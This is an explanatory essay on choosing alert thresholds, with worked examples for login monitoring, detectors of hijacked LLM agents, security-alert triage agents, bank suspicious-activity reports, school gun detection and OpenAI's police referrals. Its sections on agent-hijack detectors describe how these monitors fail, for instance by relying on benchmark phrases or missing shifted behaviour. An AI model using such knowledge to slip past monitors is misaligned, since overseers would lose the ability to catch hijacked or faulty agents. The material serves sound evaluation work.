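After a few months, the manager can replace rough guesses with measurements. She needs a set of past logins that includes every takeover she knows about and a random sample of ordinary logins. She also needs to know whether each login was really a takeover, which usually means asking the account holder.

The sample has to include odd but harmless logins as often as they really occur. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls and flag agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2 per cent of sessions were attacks and the rest were plainly harmless, 11.7 per cent of its alerts would be correct. If the rest were harmless but hard to tell from attacks, 3.9 per cent of its alerts would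 be correct.

### Labels, the curve and the operating point

Two people should label the borderline logins separately. Their agreement over all logins would be close to 100 per cent even if they often disagreed on the borderline ones, because both would label nearly every login "ordinary". Suppose they label 40 borderline logins and agree on 32. If each of them answers "takeover" half the time, they would agree on about 20 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the 12 agreements beyond chance by the 20 logins on which chance alone would leave them disagreeing, which gives 0.6. If the two disagree about what the definition covers, it needs rewriting before the agent is tested against it.

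In some cases the logs don't show whether an alert is about an attack or harmless activity. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues replayed recorded network activity containing known attacks. Of 225 alerts about attacks, 3 came from log lines that matched lines from harmless activity except for the time and process number. Their best agent missed all 3.

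Once the labels are settled, the manager plots the whole ROC curve from the agent's probabilities and marks where its actual decisions fall. If that point is on the curve, the decisions are as good as a threshold on the probabilities could make them, though it may be the wrong threshold. If the point is well below the curve, the agent's decisions don't use all the information in its probabilities.

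Abbasi and colleagues measured the operating points of two models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDrift. Both models received the same released prompt, Meta's AlignmentCheck, which is used to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set.

| Benchmark | Model | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
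| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Llama raised more than four times as many false alarms as Claude on AgentDojo, although their AUROCs were almost equal, but Claude raised more than Llama on AgentDrift. The manager therefore can't rely on a model's reputation for caution, and she should repeat the test on her own logins after any change of model, prompt or reasoning level.

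The last column comes from a formula that gives the precision at any base rate π:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

It lets her test on a set with far more takeovers than normal and still work out what share of her alerts will be real takeovers in use. For the middle threshold of the login example, with a recall of 44 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 1.57 per cent and a base rate of 0.1 per cent, it gives the 2.7 per cent found earlier. Published evaluations often skip this step. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test cases, and none varied the share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97 to 99 per cent on a set in which 87 per cent of the agent's runs had failed, and warns that at realistic failure rates most flags would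 be false alarms.

### Too few takeovers to count

Suppose the agent catches 8 of the month's 10 takeovers. Its recall is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval, which stays reliable with small counts, runs from about 49 to 94 per cent. The agent might catch nearly all takeovers or miss half of them. If it caught 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71 and 87 per cent, but at ten takeovers a month, collecting 100 cases would take ten months, and the developer may well update the model in that time.

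The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate. If the agent flags 157 of 9,990 ordinary logins in a month, that is enough data to place the rate between 1.3 and 1.8 per cent. So she soon has a good estimate of how often the agent raises false alarms, but only a poor one of how often it misses logins it should flag.

Some published results come from equally small samples. In one test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 caught 4 of 5 attacks and cleared 30 of 30 false alarms, for an accuracy of 97.1 per cent. The interval for its recall runs from 38 to 96 per cent. Clearing all 30 false alarms is still compatible with wrongly flagging 11 per cent of harmless cases, which would mean about 1,100 false alarms a month at the manager's company. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for an agent that judged six alerts.

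When the manager compares two versions of an instruction on the same logins, she should look only at the takeovers that one version caught and the other missed. If the two versions were equally good, each would catch about half of these. A split of six to none would happen by luck about 3 per cent of the time, and five to none about 6 per cent. With only ten takeovers in the set, she will notice a large improvement but not a modest one.

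### Looking for misses

Once the agent is running, she can check the logins it didn't flag. At the middle threshold, it misses 5.6 takeovers a month among 9,839 unflagged logins, or about 1 in 1,760. If she investigates 100 of them at random, she has a 5 or 6 per cent chance of finding at least one takeover. She would need about 1,200 checks for an even chance. Even 300 clean checks would be weak reassurance, because the true share of takeovers among unflagged logins could be as high as 1 per cent, or about 98 a month.

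She will find more missed takeovers if she concentrates on logins just below the threshold. In the example, about 510 ordinary logins and 2.5 takeovers score between 1.5 and 2.15, so roughly 1 login in 200 in this band is a takeover. The band holds 5 per cent of the unflagged logins but 45 per cent of the missed takeovers.

If she treated these checks as a random sample, she would conclude that the agent misses nearly nine times as many takeovers as it does. She would also never find an intruder whose login looked entirely normal if she checked nothing else. She can correct both problems by checking a share of every band and weighting the results. For example, if she checks one in 5 logins near the threshold and one in 50 of the rest, each takeover she finds counts as 5 or 50, respectively. The estimate is right on average, but it jumps whenever she finds a takeover in the lower band.

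Testers can plant suspicious events instead of waiting for real ones. With the manager's permission, a colleague could enter a few wrong passwords and then sign in to the warehouse account from a borrowed phone that the company has no record of. If the agent catches 40 of 50 such logins, its estimated recall is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 67 to 89 per cent.

That interval accounts only for sampling error. It applies to real intruders only if they behave like her colleagues, who know the office routines and can imagine only certain kinds of attack. Planted events may also share a feature that gives them away. In AgentDojo, 99.6 per cent of the hijacked runs contain at least one of five fixed phrases, and none of the harmless runs contain any. Abbasi and colleagues found that a simple word-counting detector trained on this benchmark reached an AUROC of 0.996. The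 same kind of detector trained on AgentDrift scored 0.520 on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing.

The manager also has to keep planted takeovers separate from real ones when she fits a threshold. If she counted 50 planted takeovers along with the 10 real ones, takeovers would seem six times as common as they are. At a cost ratio of 100, this would lower the fitted score threshold from 2.15 to 1.25 and raise false alarms from 157 to about 1,050 a month.

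### Tests of agents that triage security alerts

Analysts in a large organisation's security operations centre decide which automatic alerts need investigation. Tsegai and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could do the first round of this work. Each agent received one alert, searched the surrounding logs, and either closed the alert or escalated it to a person. The test used 1,247 alerts from four days of activity, and 225 of them (18 per cent) came from attacks.

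All five common agent designs, running on GPT-4.1, missed at least 40 per cent of the attacks. The best design, which made a few searches and answered in one pass, caught 59.6 per cent, and its scores imply a precision of about 99 per cent. An analyst who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm would want it to escalate far more often.

A lower threshold might not have been enough, though, because the agents often had little evidence to judge. The best design closed 80 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 28 per cent when at least one did. The agents seem to have taken an empty result as a sign of innocence. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 25 wrong decisions in review but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

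The researchers then built AIDA, in which one model gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without access to the reasoning behind it, and a third decides. The third model needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to escalate one. AIDA caught 96.9 per cent of the attacks with a precision of 94.8 per cent. On a subset of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering model alone caught 92.6 per cent of the attacks with a precision of 90.9 per cent.

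These attacks may have been unusually easy to separate from harmless activity. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both measures. A second scenario had more varied attacks and a base rate of 5.9 per cent. AIDA's precision there was 90.5 per cent. Its recall was 95 per cent, but there were only 20 attacks, of which it caught 19, so the interval runs from 76 to 99 per cent.

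Both base rates are still high. *CORTEX* (2025) cites studies in which nearly 99 per cent of a centre's alerts were false. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts in the main test. At that rate, about 45 per cent of its escalations would be correct if 1 per cent of alerts came from attacks, and about 8 per cent if 0.1 per cent did.

The results also depended heavily on the model. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on the 300 alerts with five open models without changing the instructions.

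| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.8% | 75.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 86.8% | 61.1% |
| Gemma4 31B | 63.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.0% | 92.6% |

Gemma caught every attack and raised about 31 false alarms, while GPT-OSS missed 21 of the 54 attacks and raised about 5.

Agents do far worse when they must search logs that no detector has narrowed down, which is closer to the login monitor's job. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave agents databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of malicious events. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8 per cent of the malicious events. Newer models have since replaced all five, and requiring exact times makes the test strict, but the gap between this result and the triage results is very large.

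### When people complain only about false alarms

The manager hears about false alarms but rarely about misses, so complaints tend to push the threshold only upwards. Alert triage has the same problem because, as Tsegai and colleagues note, a closed alert may get no further review.

Suppose her colleagues complain about 157 false alarms a month, and she raises the score threshold from 2.15 to 2.75, which leaves only one a day. The complaints drop by four-fifths, but the agent now catches 2.3 takeovers a month instead of 4.4. At her own cost ratio of 100, total harm rises from the equivalent of 717 false alarms to about 803. Nothing in her inbox shows that she is now acting as though a miss were only 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

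She could be right to respond if her colleagues had stopped reading the alerts. *CORTEX* cites the data breach at the retailer Target as a case where important signals went unnoticed among too many alerts. But then she should base the new threshold on how many alerts her colleagues can read, and knowingly accept the misses.

Automatic checks may not reveal the misses either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, nearly all of which kept passing while the system was failing silently. Having a person use the product revealed more of these failures than any other method, so the team set aside half an hour a week for it. A language model that reviewed the previous day's output also found real faults, two of them in itself. The manager could likewise spend half an hour a week reviewing unflagged logins.

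### The prevalence effect

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an early experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

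*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, and the shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change, so they moved to a stricter point on the same ROC curve. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

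Some of this shift is reasonable, since a rarer event calls for stronger evidence if misses and false alarms each do as much harm as before. The shift is harmful when missing the target, such as a tumour or a bomb, is so serious that the searcher should have kept a low threshold anyway.

The threshold rose more in studies where people were told after every image whether they had been right than in studies without feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms a correct "no", which encourages people to keep answering "no". The people in these studies did learn about their misses, while the manager mostly learns about false alarms, so her threshold will probably be pushed up more strongly. Without any feedback, people in some sorting tasks lower their threshold instead, counting milder cases as the category grows rare. A colleague who reviews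 alerts all day and never learns how they turned out could therefore become too suspicious.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of seven remedies, including searching in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. A manager who plants takeovers to keep her colleagues alert should expect both results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases in simulated screening did no better than having two people read each image.

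Changing the question worked better. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item most like a target in every display, whether or not a target was there, and the low-prevalence effect shrank greatly in three experiments. Compiling the daily list of the five most suspicious logins requires a similar judgement.

It is still an open question whether language models show the prevalence effect. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied a related question by having three small models call a tool repeatedly, with failure rates from 20 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest at the 5 per cent rate, averaging 28 words, and levelled off at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. Mao measured the length of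 the explanations and the models' stated confidence, but not how many failures the models overlooked.

The manager could test her own agent by putting the same 20 takeovers in a batch of 40 logins and a batch of 2,000, so that takeovers make up half of the first batch and 1 per cent of the second. An agent that judges each login in a new conversation can't learn the rate from earlier logins, so its decisions on the 20 takeovers should be the same in both batches. An agent that works through a long list in one conversation might change its threshold as it goes.

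### Drift

A threshold that was right in spring can be wrong by autumn. Suppose a leaked password list makes takeovers ten times as common, so that 100 of the month's 10,000 logins are takeovers. The odds against a takeover fall from 999 to 99, and for a cost ratio of 100 the best score threshold becomes

x = 1 + ½ ln(99 / 100) = 0.995

or about 1.0, compared with 2.15 before. The threshold on belief stays at 0.99 per cent.

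| Takeovers a month | Score threshold | False alarms | Takeovers caught | Precision | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 157 | 4.4 | 2.7% | 717 |
| 100 | 2.15 (unchanged) | 156 | 44 | 22% | 5,755 |
| 100 | 1.00 (adjusted) | 1,583 | 84 | 5.1% | 3,157 |

If she leaves the score threshold unchanged, the agent seems to improve, because it sends about as many false alarms as before and one alert in five is now real instead of one in 37. But it also misses 56 takeovers a month instead of 5.6. A sudden rise in precision is therefore a reason to check whether the base rate has changed.

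An agent with a threshold on its belief doesn't need a new one, but the manager may have to tell it about the leak.

Ordinary behaviour can change too, for instance when the company buys everyone a new laptop. Abbasi and colleagues simulated a similar change by hiding tool names from detectors that had learned to use those names. With every name hidden and the threshold unchanged, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent, and another's rose from under 5 to 74 per cent.

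A threshold fitted to reviewed cases, as in the emergency triage study, makes up for poor calibration only while conditions are stable. Suppose the manager's fitted threshold is 10 per cent on the agent's own scale. If a model update makes the agent give 5 per cent to logins it used to rate at 10 per cent, it will stop reporting them. If takeovers become more common and the agent's ratings don't reflect it, the threshold will be too high even though the model hasn't changed.

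She might try to reset the threshold without new labels by choosing the value that restores the old number of alerts. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on detectors facing an unfamiliar field of work, using 200 unlabelled sessions. One detector's false-alarm rate, which had risen above 50 per cent, fell to between 22 and 31 per cent. When they assumed an attack rate of 2 per cent, another detector's recall fell to between 12 and 27 per cent. Restoring the alert count also assumes that attacks are as common as before, which is often in doubt.

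Fresh cases known to be normal can help more. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a detector compared an agent's runs with old normal runs. It ranked failures less well after the agent's behaviour changed, and new normal runs restored the ranking. No threshold can help a detector that can no longer rank problem cases above normal ones. Every detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, so at any threshold it would have flagged harmless sessions about as often as hijacked ones.

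## Recognising over-sensitive and under-sensitive systems in use

The office manager can test her agent because she can investigate her own logins. People who judge a bank's monitoring, a school's gun detector or a chatbot company's safety team usually see only the alerts and an occasional disaster, and both can mislead. Many false alarms may be acceptable if the system catches a rare and terrible event, and a decision that was reasonable at the time can still lead to a terrible miss. It helps to know who chose the threshold, which kind of error had little effect on that person, and how the failure came to light.

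### Banks' suspicious activity reports

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves the proceeds of crime or is an attempt to evade the reporting rules, among other grounds. Knowing and suspecting are very different levels of belief, and the rule attaches no probability to either. "Has reason to suspect" is even vaguer, because an examiner may apply it years later, knowing what the transaction turned out to be. Each bank therefore has to choose its own threshold.

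The two errors burden different people. If a bank reports an honest customer, it loses some staff time, and a government agency has to read the report. If the bank fails to report a money launderer, it may be fined. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of how this affects reporting. In the model, banks monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and the agency uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. When fines are excessive, banks also report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes the reports less informative.

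A simpler calculation than Takáts's shows the effect. Suppose each report costs the bank 200 in staff time, whether or not the suspicion is right, and each launderer it fails to report costs it an average of 20,000 in fines, counting launderers who are never discovered. The threshold is the first cost divided by the second, as with referring a login to a person, so it is 200/20,000, or 1 per cent. If the fines rise tenfold, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent.

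Suppose the bank screens 10,000 transactions, 10 of which involve money laundering, with a detector as good as the one in the login example. The agency has time to investigate 100 reports and picks them at random because they all look alike.

| Expected fine | Bank files at a belief of | Reports | Laundering reported, of 10 | Laundering found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | about 160 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
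| 200,000 | 0.1% | about 1,590 | 8.4 | 0.5 |

The higher fine nearly doubles the laundering the bank reports, but the agency finds only a fifth as much as under the lower fine. In the published version of his paper, Takáts describes this as more reports providing less information. The loss would disappear if every report included an accurate probability, since the agency could investigate the 100 most suspicious transactions and find about 3.7 cases at either level of fine. But a bank that fears a fine for playing down a suspicion has little reason to give a probability as low as 0.1 per cent.

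Takáts found the empirical evidence consistent with his model, but evidence from Italy complicates that conclusion. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing the change in reporting at banks after the authorities inspected them with the change at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, notably when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

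Both findings could be right. More pressure from the authorities produces reports worth reading if a bank's threshold is too high, but mostly noise if it is already very low. A rise in the number of reports doesn't show which has happened, so someone has to check how useful the additional reports are.

### What the 2025 clarifications changed

The cost of documenting a decision not to file also encourages banks to file. Suppose a bank has to spend 150 on documenting each such decision. Filing then costs only 50 more than not filing, and the threshold drops from 1 per cent to 50/20,000, or 0.25 per cent. If documenting the decision cost as much as the report, the bank would do best to report every transaction it had reviewed, however innocent it looked.

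According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, Treasury Under Secretary Hurley acknowledged in September 2025 banks' complaint about "increasingly onerous" documentation of decisions not to file a suspicious activity report. The following month, FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to four common questions. They stated that no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to file, and that if a bank chooses to do so, a short statement will suffice in most cases (text released by the credit union regulator, NCUA, 2025).

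Banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and some customers split up their deposits to avoid this. Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements* explains that a transaction at or just below $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank also needs grounds to think that the customer is trying to evade the rule. A bank that reports every deposit of $9,500 is treating a possible sign of evasion as evasion itself, and raising the threshold on an overall score would be a clumsy way to correct that.

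The regulators also confirmed that banks need not carry out a separate review of a customer after filing a report and can rely on their usual monitoring instead (Orrick, *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements*, 2025). This may reduce repeat reports about the same customer. But it also means that a first report creates less work, which lowers the threshold a little under the formula above.

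FinCEN (2025) presented the answers as a way to move resources from low-value activity to serious threats. They may help a little, but they don't reduce what a missed launderer costs the bank. The same Mondaq commentary on the $10,000 rule still describes documenting decisions not to file as prudent. A compliance officer who follows that advice will still do most of the work that the regulators meant to remove.

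### Gun detection on school cameras

Omnilert sells software that scans footage from schools' existing security cameras for guns. In 2025 the software was involved in two well-known failures, a false alarm in Maryland and a missed gun in Tennessee. Neither failure shows much about where the software's detection threshold should be.

On the evening of 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Several police officers arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. According to The Baltimore Banner, they found only the crisp packet.

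Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. Omnilert's alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer reached the school at 7:23, seventeen minutes after the cancellation.

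The detector made the first error. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it. Maryland's inspector general for education later concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, according to The Baltimore Banner. People also disagreed about the image. Omnilert's monitoring team judged that it showed a gun and forwarded it, but the district's reviewers decided that it didn't. When police showed Allen the image, he saw a bag of chips. If Omnilert is right that the object still looks like a gun to most people, a threshold strict enough to exclude it would probably also exclude some real guns.

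The inspector general also found that the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1 per cent had required a call to the police. A trained reviewer was supposed to check each alert before anyone called the police. Even 10,000 alerts over two years would be about 14 a day for the whole district, which a central office could look through in minutes. When a check is this quick and a missed gun could get people killed, a low threshold for sending alerts to a reviewer makes sense, even if few of them lead to a police call.

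The police needed a much higher threshold, and the reviewers applied one when they cancelled the alert. The principal accidentally bypassed it because she didn't notice the cancellation until after she had spoken to police. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general's investigators observed that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message.

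Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) describes sending alerts to several people as a form of redundancy, so that a real gun doesn't go unnoticed because one person is at lunch. But each recipient is also another way for a cancelled alert to reach the police. If each of 15 people independently had a 2 per cent chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26 per cent.

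Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told the Banner that there had been no false positives in the district. He also described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, so he may not count an alert about a toy gun as false. The two districts' figures are comparable only if both define a false positive the same way.

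The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district had already retrained its administrators. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that a few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School, where they moved students, searched the building and found no weapon. If the district's reviewers validated that alert, better training for principals could not have prevented the search.

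Allen's family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none and noted that the software detects objects and does not consider a person's race. But a detector that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group, for instance if it is less accurate in some lighting and on some skin tones. To check for this, the district would have to compare false-alarm rates between groups of students.

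### The gun that the cameras missed

In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville opened fire in the cafeteria, killing another student and then himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but raised no alert about his pistol.

A school district spokesperson said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert gave a different account, which WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* printed in full. The company said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, which was pointing at another part of the room. It also understood that the shooter had kept the gun hidden until he fired.

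The remedy depends on where the gun was. If it was in the picture but too small to recognise, a lower threshold or a sharper camera might have helped the software detect it. If it was outside the picture, the software had nothing to score, and even a threshold of zero would have made no difference unless the software raised alerts about empty scenes. Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later detected guns drawn by police. That is good evidence that the system was switched on and could recognise a gun in plain view, but it doesn't show whether the system could have recognised a pistol across a large room.

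A detector can catch a gun only if the gun is visible to a camera that runs the software, so it will miss any gun hidden in a bag. If a quarter of the cameras run the software and a gun comes into view of just one camera, even a perfect detector has a one-in-four chance of catching it. If the gun passes three cameras, each with an independent one-in-four chance of running the software, the detector's chance rises to 58 per cent. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its detector recognises 95 per cent of visible guns while the school misses most of the guns that students bring in.

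The district decided how many cameras to equip with Omnilert. The Maryland study gives licensing costs of $100 to $300 per camera per year and notes that school systems typically select a subset. Leaving a camera out saves a known sum every year but creates a small risk of missing a gun later. After the shooting, Nashville's schools added Omnilert to more cameras and installed a second detection system in all middle and high schools. Antonyous Henin, one of the wounded students, is suing Omnilert.

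### Walk-through scanners

Schools can also scan students for hidden weapons at the entrance. With these scanners, staff can adjust the sensitivity, and they deal with the effects of a low threshold every morning.

Education Week (2023) reported that the scanners in Urbana, Illinois, consistently flagged water bottles and Chromebook laptops as weapons. Administrators told the magazine that lowering the sensitivity would reduce false alarms but might make the scanners worse at detecting guns. According to the Maryland study, detection of weapons, especially small knives, also depends on the sensitivity setting. Devices that combine metal detection with cameras and AI cost Maryland school systems about $100,000 each, compared with $17,500 for simpler walk-through detectors, and still produce false alarms.

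Suppose 1,000 students arrive in half an hour and the scanner flags 15 per cent of them. If each search takes a minute, the school needs five people searching for the full half hour. The Maryland study found that three or four staff at each entrance is ideal and that many school systems can't afford to hire anyone for the job. Two people could search only 60 of the 150 flagged students in that time, so staff would have to let the queue grow, search carelessly, or turn the sensitivity down.

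The pressure to turn down the sensitivity is strong because staff notice the false alarms but not the misses, as with the office manager's logins. A school could check for misses by having an adult carry an approved test object through the entrance at random times.

Charlotte-Mecklenburg schools in North Carolina reduced the burden without changing the setting. Officials made videos showing students how to hold commonly misidentified objects in their outstretched hands, so that staff could see what had triggered the sensor. The scanner may raise as many alarms as before, but each one takes less time to check. Under the earlier rule for referring cases to a person, a quicker check justifies a lower threshold.

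### OpenAI's referrals to the police

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Global News (2026) and others later reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers concluded that it had broken the company's rules but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's standard for contacting the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police.

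The cause is easier to trace here than in ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies, because the detector had picked out the right account from those of hundreds of millions of users. The account was suspicious enough for a ban but didn't meet the higher standard for a referral.

That standard set separate requirements for how likely an attack was ("credible"), how soon it might happen ("imminent") and what the user had written ("planning"). O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible several months earlier, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The change therefore affected both what counted as evidence of danger and how much of it reviewers needed.

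If OpenAI changed the criteria several months before O'Leary's letter of 26 February, it probably did so before the shooting. OpenAI still didn't report the banned account to the police, because a new threshold affects old cases only if someone reviews them again. According to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), OpenAI was later asked to review the cases it had already flagged.

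OpenAI also missed a second ChatGPT account that the shooter had used, because its system for catching banned users who return did not identify it. The company discovered the account after police released the shooter's name. More flexible referral criteria would not have helped, since the account never reached a reviewer. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds it uses to detect violence automatically.

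In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a later allegation, made in a media report, that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and had engaged in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If this is accurate, OpenAI may have had access to considerably stronger evidence than the word "scenarios" suggests.

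### The case against a lower threshold

One terrible miss isn't enough to show that OpenAI should report far more people. To judge the old threshold, we would need to know how many other users had written similar things, how many of them went on to hurt someone, and how a police visit would have affected the rest. O'Leary gave no such figures.

When very few users are planning attacks, even an accurate process refers mostly innocent people. Suppose 30 of 300 million users are planning an attack, and OpenAI's process catches 27 of them while wrongly referring only one in 100,000 of the others. The police would receive the names of about 3,000 innocent people along with the 27, so fewer than one referral in 100 would be correct. Many of the innocent people would be novelists, role-players or people in distress.

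Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that any such system will have false positives. His examples were automatic reporting of child abuse images, which has caught parents who photographed their child in the bath, and no-fly lists, from which innocent people have struggled to remove their names. OpenAI gave similar reasons for its high threshold, saying that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of involving police unnecessarily, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*.

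Many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed, before the shooting, that it scanned conversations and might report threats against other people to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). At that time, a needless referral could bring the company bad publicity, while a missed one would usually go unnoticed.

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things that OpenAI doesn't. They had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. Suppose the chats alone implied a one in 1,000 chance that the user would attack someone, and a history like this is 50 times as common among attackers as among other users with similar chats. Together, they would imply a chance of nearly 5 per cent, which neither OpenAI nor the police could have calculated from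 their own information alone.

But to let the police do this, OpenAI would have to pass on every user with a one-in-1,000 chance of violence, and 999 of each 1,000 would be harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next. Checking a name against existing records and deleting it if nothing turns up is much less intrusive than sending officers to the door, but a single threshold for "telling the police" has to cover both.

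In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for allegedly failing to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, as reported in iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). If courts or legislators make missed threats very expensive for OpenAI while needless referrals cost it little, the company will have the same incentive to over-report as the banks in Takáts's model. Police could then receive so many weak reports that they overlook a strong one.

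### Finding the cause

When a system fails, an investigator first needs to establish whether it received the evidence. If it did, the investigator can compare the score it gave the case with the scores of harmless cases, then trace what people did with the alert. An investigation of Antioch would end at the first step because, by Omnilert's account, the system never received the evidence. An investigation of Kenwood would go on to examine how people handled the alert.

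The score of a single case is seldom enough to distinguish a bad threshold from a poor detector. Suppose the system missed a takeover that scored just below the threshold. If 2,000 ordinary logins scored between the takeover and the threshold, lowering the threshold enough to catch similar takeovers would add 2,000 false alarms. The manager would do better to look for new evidence, such as whether the employee had approved the login on her phone.

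| Cause | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold too low | The highest-scoring alerts are often real, but people have stopped reading because weak ones outnumber them | Raise the threshold, or add a cheap check before anyone acts |
| Threshold too high | Nearly every alert is real, and checks just below the threshold keep finding more real events | Lower the threshold, and review old cases that would now qualify |
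| Poor detector | Real and harmless cases get similar scores, so every threshold allows too many errors | Give the detector better evidence or replace it |
| Bad definition | Alerts describe events correctly but the user doesn't care about them, or reviewers agree on the facts and disagree on the label | Rewrite the definition with exceptions and borderline cases |
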